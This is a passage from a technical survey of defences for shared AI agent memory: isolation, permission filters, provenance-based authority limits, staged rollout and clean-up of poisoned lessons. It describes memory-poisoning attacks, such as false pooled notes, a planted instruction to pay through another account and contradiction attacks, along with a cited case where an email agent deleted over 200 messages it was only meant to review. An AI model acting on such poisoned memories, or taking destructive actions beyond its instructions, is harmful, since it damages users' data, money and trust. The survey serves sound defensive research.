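AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, part of its 2026 guidance for companies that build agents, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant, agent or group. It also recommends giving each agent permission only for the storage paths it needs and requiring an explicit grant for access across a boundary. AWS accepts shared paths that a company sets up deliberately, such as a product knowledge base for all its support agents. It further recommends alarms for agents that write unusually often and staff exercises that simulate poisoning. Microsoft advises companies to enforce memory boundaries in software outside the model, because prompts are not a reliable barrier. Neither company reports measurements to support its advice.

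Some evidence suggests that partial measures leave gaps. So and colleagues tried 54 ways of writing and searching the notes in the *Whose Credential Is It?* tests with shared logins. Another user's login turned up for 28.9% to 99.6% of the apps that tasks required, and only dividing the store by user prevented this.

With separate stores, the web shop's false note cannot reach the charity directly or through a distilled skill. The web shop's own agents can still read the note, and an email or a web page can still poison the shop's memory. A company with 500 employees is itself a sizeable pool. Full separation also loses the benefits of sharing, such as ShareMem's gains on unfamiliar websites.

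### Collaborative Memory: sharing by permission

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe a design that allows some sharing. Each user has private memory, and a second tier holds notes that users can share. Every note carries a permanent record of who contributed it and when, which agents produced it, and which resources they used, such as a database or a tool. The system also tracks which agents each user may call and which resources each agent may use, and these permissions can change at any time. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read note m if

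A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) is the set of agents that produced the note, and A(u, t) is the set of agents the user is now allowed to call. R(m) is the set of resources used to make the note, and R(a, t) is the set of resources the current agent is now allowed to use. Suppose a finance agent wrote a note after reading the payroll database. Users who aren't allowed to call the finance agent can't get the note, and neither can agents without access to payroll. If the company withdraws one of these permissions, the note becomes unavailable at the next request.

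This condition protects secrets but does little against false lessons. The web shop's Stripe note came from the vendor's ordinary coding agent and Stripe's public interface. The charity is allowed to use both, so its agent is allowed to read the note.

In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a note derived from several sources gets only the permissions that all of them share. If customers A and B may read one source, and B and C may read the other, only B may read the resulting note. A note derived from a hundred customers' private records would usually have no permitted readers, so the vendor would have to decide explicitly to release it.

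### MemClaw: tests of a live service

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026), Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they had built. Each company can divide its agents into groups called fleets. An agent with a low trust level should not be able to read another fleet's notes, but the researchers found that it could do so by supplying a note's ID. The service had identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched notes by ID checked only which company the agent belonged to. The researchers fixed the gap the next day, and low-trust agents then failed in all 36 attempts to read across fleets.

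When searches used a company-wide key and a filter for the searcher's fleet, 72 of 164 returned a secret that the simulated agent had no right to see. A separate test with 80 searches from other fleets found no leaks, so the rate evidently depends on the set-up. All of these tests took place within one company's account. Margalit and colleagues say that MemClaw rejects one company's requests for another's notes, but they did not test that boundary, which would separate the web shop from the charity.

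Another test of MemClaw added notes that contradicted older ones. MemClaw is supposed to mark the old note as outdated, and it did so in all 90 cases where both notes entered the store. But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of the 400 notes before the contradiction check could run. "Stripe returns 200 for a refused request" and "Stripe returns 429 for a refused request" differ by one number, so the filter could easily reject a correction as a copy. A false note that arrived first would then stay in place. The count of 206 overstates the problem, because the test program had a limited stock of sentences and some of the rejected notes really were duplicates.

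Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first. In a pool with many customers, this would create a different risk. The newer note replaces the older one, so an attacker could remove a true lesson by contradicting it.

### Limiting what a lesson can authorise

A vendor that does share lessons between customers can restrict the actions those lessons lead to. It should trust a stored claim no more than the claim's least trusted source, however often a model summarises it.

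Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply this principle with a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The software labels each memory by the channel it came through, and the model that writes the memory cannot change the label. From lowest to highest, the levels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If sources o₁, o₂ and so on support a claim q, then

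authority(q) ≤ the lowest of authority(o₁), authority(o₂), …

Before a tool runs, the software finds the memories that supplied details such as the payee or web address and compares the lowest level among them with the level that the action requires. An agent can look something up on the basis of external text, but needs user history to open a saved workflow. It needs the user's confirmation to send a message, delete a file, make a payment or change a password. A claim can move up a level only if the system records a confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action.

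For example, suppose the charity has told its agent to ask before making any payment. A payment to a supplier fails, and the agent retrieves a pooled lesson with instructions to check the body of Stripe's reply and then pay at once through a different account. The lesson has been summarised twice, but the account number came from another customer's session, so it still ranks as external. The agent may use the lesson to explain what might have gone wrong and look up the failed payment. The software blocks the new payment until the charity confirms it, because another customer's instruction to pay at once cannot override the charity's instruction to ask.

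The same limit would not stop the false note about 200 responses. The charity asked for checkout code, so the agent has permission to write it, and the false claim ends up in the code. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a trust label records where a memory came from, not whether it is true.

Without protection, memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action in 28 of 30 invented cases. With Xu and colleagues' software, no attack succeeded in the main tests, which follows from the design because those tests counted exactly the actions that the software forbids. Their tests with damaged records are more informative. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they removed 20% of the source information, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of user-confirmed actions. The check itself added about 0.15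 milliseconds.

Written labels were not enough without this check. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the memories, 26 of 30 attacks succeeded with ordinary summaries and 29 of 30 succeeded with summaries that mentioned their sources.

### Binding authority to the origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives a similar design a formal guarantee. An untrusted memory can lose the record of its origin when the agent summarises it or a trusted tool repeats it. An attacker can also plant several copies that seem to confirm one another. Under Louck's rules, an untrusted memory cannot supply a critical detail, such as a payee, unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the action. The sources must have separate owners and share no underlying data, as the charity's supplier register and its bank do. Each approval is valid once, for one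 tool, payee and amount. Confirmations from other customers would not count, however many there were, because Louck treats other users' messages as untrusted.

Louck checked the rules with a program that examines every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three memory slots and up to two sessions. None of the 3,270 states allowed a forbidden action. The program also verified that no single step from a safe state leads to an unsafe one, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. The guarantee holds only if the system labels every origin correctly.

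In tests on eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time against a defence that relied on recorded links between memories. With Louck's rules, none of the 192 attempts for each kind of disguise succeeded. With Mem0, the rules also cut attack success from 50% to zero over 96 episodes.

In a wider set of tests, agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks both with and without the defence. When Louck removed the option of confirming untrusted details, this fell to about 77%, so banning such details outright would stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. When an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third source stopped them. Customers who often lack a second source would have to approve more actions themselves. Neither study tested whether users start approving requests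 without reading them.

Neither study covers memory shared across tenants or agents, and neither design stops a false memory from influencing an answer. They also do not fully solve the problem of lost user instructions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* describes a February 2026 case in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting while compressing its context. The agent then deleted over 200 messages that it was only supposed to review. Louck's check would probably have allowed this because no untrusted memory prompted the deletion, whereas Xu and colleagues' policy requires confirmation for every deletion. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes checking actions against the complete, ordered record of what the user said, so that a summary cannot silently drop an instruction.

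A less restrictive approach gives the agent better information and lets it decide what to do. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on files that one skill saves and another later reads. The software reminds the agent where each file came from, and a second model reviews actions before the agent takes them. Attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, while completion of legitimate tasks rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. The added software accounted for 4.3% of the tokens used. The second model also looks for factual support, so it can catch some false claims that permission checks miss. But the agent can ignore the advice, so this approach doesn't guarantee protection.

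### Releasing shared lessons gradually

A vendor can treat a new lesson like a software update and keep it out of general use until it passes several checks. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that systems need explicit rules for which private memories become shared. The argument is mainly conceptual and draws on records from one running system.

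Human reviewers should see the raw records as well as the lesson distilled from them, because distillation may hide warning signs from people, as it did from the model in the SkillJack tests. Reviewers also need the customers' permission to read those records. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study that used invented users, recommends asking for consent before sharing a user's experience and letting users inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

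The vendor can then run an agent on the same tasks with and without the lesson. It should compare the agent's actions, such as which files it deleted and where it sent data, as well as its scores, because PoisonedEvolution produced a harmful skill that was still useful for ordinary spreadsheet work. This test can still miss rare problems. If a lesson causes harm on one relevant task in 200, a test with 100 relevant tasks has only a 39% chance of including a harmful case.

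A staged rollout gives the lesson to a few customers first. Suppose 2,000 customers each have 20 relevant tasks a week, and the same lesson goes to 5% of them. The expected number of harmful outcomes in the first week is 10, compared with 200 if everyone gets it. But if customers notice and report only one harmful outcome in ten, there is still a 37% chance that the vendor receives no reports that week. An attacker could also write a lesson that causes harm only in a kind of task that the first group rarely does. Staged rollout is common for ordinary software, but its value for shared lessons is inferred and has not been measured.

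Versioning makes a bad release easier to reverse. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes shared workspaces with a version history, where a colleague's edits do not affect the published version. Owners and stewards can change the shared material, while viewers can only use it. A vendor could give customers the viewer role and let its own staff publish lessons. It should also log which version each session used, in case a lesson turns out to be false.

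### Removing a bad lesson and everything built on it

Deleting a poisoned record works well if agents read the record directly. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the record and searching again restored the clean answer in over 90% of cases where the record had changed it. Deletion works much less well after the record has been distilled into a skill. Ying and colleagues deleted the original records behind the poisoned skills in the SkillJack tests, and 80% of the attacks that had worked through a skill still succeeded, meaning that the system selected a flagged skill.

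To find everything that came from a bad record, the vendor needs to know each item's parents, meaning the records that went into it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) defines an item's roots by following these links back to records that have no parents. Suppose a model merges the false Stripe note with a note about a shipping service to make a general rule. The charity's agent follows the rule, and its session produces a third note. The rule and the third note both have the two original notes as their roots, so searching for items rooted in the false note finds both. If the system did not record that the charity's agent had read the rule, the third note would look like an independent discovery and be missed in the clean-up.

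Software has to record the links between an item and its sources when it creates the item. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) has ordinary code, rather than the model, list the records that the model read, and it sets aside any output whose sources are missing. MemClaw preserved the links in all 50 test chains of four notes, although the test program had supplied them. Ding and colleagues warn that many summaries have already destroyed the information needed to trace them to their sources.

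Recording everything also has a drawback, because a skill distilled from 60 sessions has all 60 as parents, even those that contributed nothing. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between all the items derived from a corrected record and the subset whose correct answer changes. If the shipping note were the false one, the advice to check the body of a reply could still be right for Stripe. This distinction suits honest mistakes better than attacks, because a malicious record can add harmful instructions to a skill whose main advice is still correct.

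In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose withdrawing all affected items first, then rebuilding whatever can be rebuilt from the remaining records. Each rebuilt item must pass a test before it returns to use. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items in use after a source changed or disappeared. If the links between sources and items are complete, withdrawal reduces this share to zero by design. Rebuilding is harder, and after a deletion the method restored 22.4% of the items it tried to repair on a tool-use benchmark and only 5.1% on a long-term memory benchmark. Across all the tests, it nearly matched an exhaustive repair with 57% to 76% of the work.

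Clean-up can also damage legitimate records. *MemSecBench* (2026) covered 310 attack cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Clean-up removed the malicious content in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, but only 62.5% also passed the check that legitimate memories had survived. *memorywire* (2026) tested recovery from 30 bad entries. None of the automatic methods could remove a harmful instruction from a true and useful memory without destroying the memory, so the system set such entries aside for human review. Text-only detectors scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores zero, while methods based on provenance or earlier versions did better.

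Restoring a version from before the attack is simpler, but it removes everything added since. If a pool gains 1,000 notes a day and the vendor discovers the attack after 30 days, restoring would delete about 30,000 notes to remove three bad ones. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-evolving agents, advise setting a bad item aside and recording its links before deleting it, since deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find the rest. They also point out that a clean-up can cover only the derived items the vendor has found. Lin and colleagues describe tests that check whether deleted information returns in a later session.

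These measures don't repair work that agents have already done. If the charity's agent used the false Stripe note, its checkout code will still treat refused payments as successful after the vendor removes the bad entries from the pool. The vendor has to find every session that used the note, or anything derived from it, and tell the affected customers what to check.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it blocks | What it misses | What it costs |
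|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each customer | False lessons and leaks between customers | Poisoning within one customer | The benefits of pooling |
| Permission filters on a shared store | Access to notes outside the reader's permissions | False notes that the reader may see; requests that bypass the filter | Up-to-date permissions and checks on every access route |
| Authority limits | Payments, deletions and similar actions based only on pooled text | False answers, faulty code and wrongly labelled sources | More requests for confirmation and reliable source labels |
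| Human review | Obvious harm and private details | Plausible false claims | Staff time and slower sharing |
| Tests with and without the lesson | Harm that appears in the test tasks | Rare cases and tasks that the tests do not cover | Computing time, test accounts and regular updates |
| Staged rollout | Wide exposure to faults that early users report | Silent errors and attacks aimed at later users | Slower sharing, and harm to some early users |
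| Return to an earlier version | Everything that entered after the chosen date | Older poison and work that agents have already done | Honest lessons added since that date |
| Tracing and withdrawing derived items | Summaries, skills and notes with recorded links to the bad entry | Items with missing links and work that agents have already done | Detailed logs, and useful lessons that the vendor cannot rebuild |
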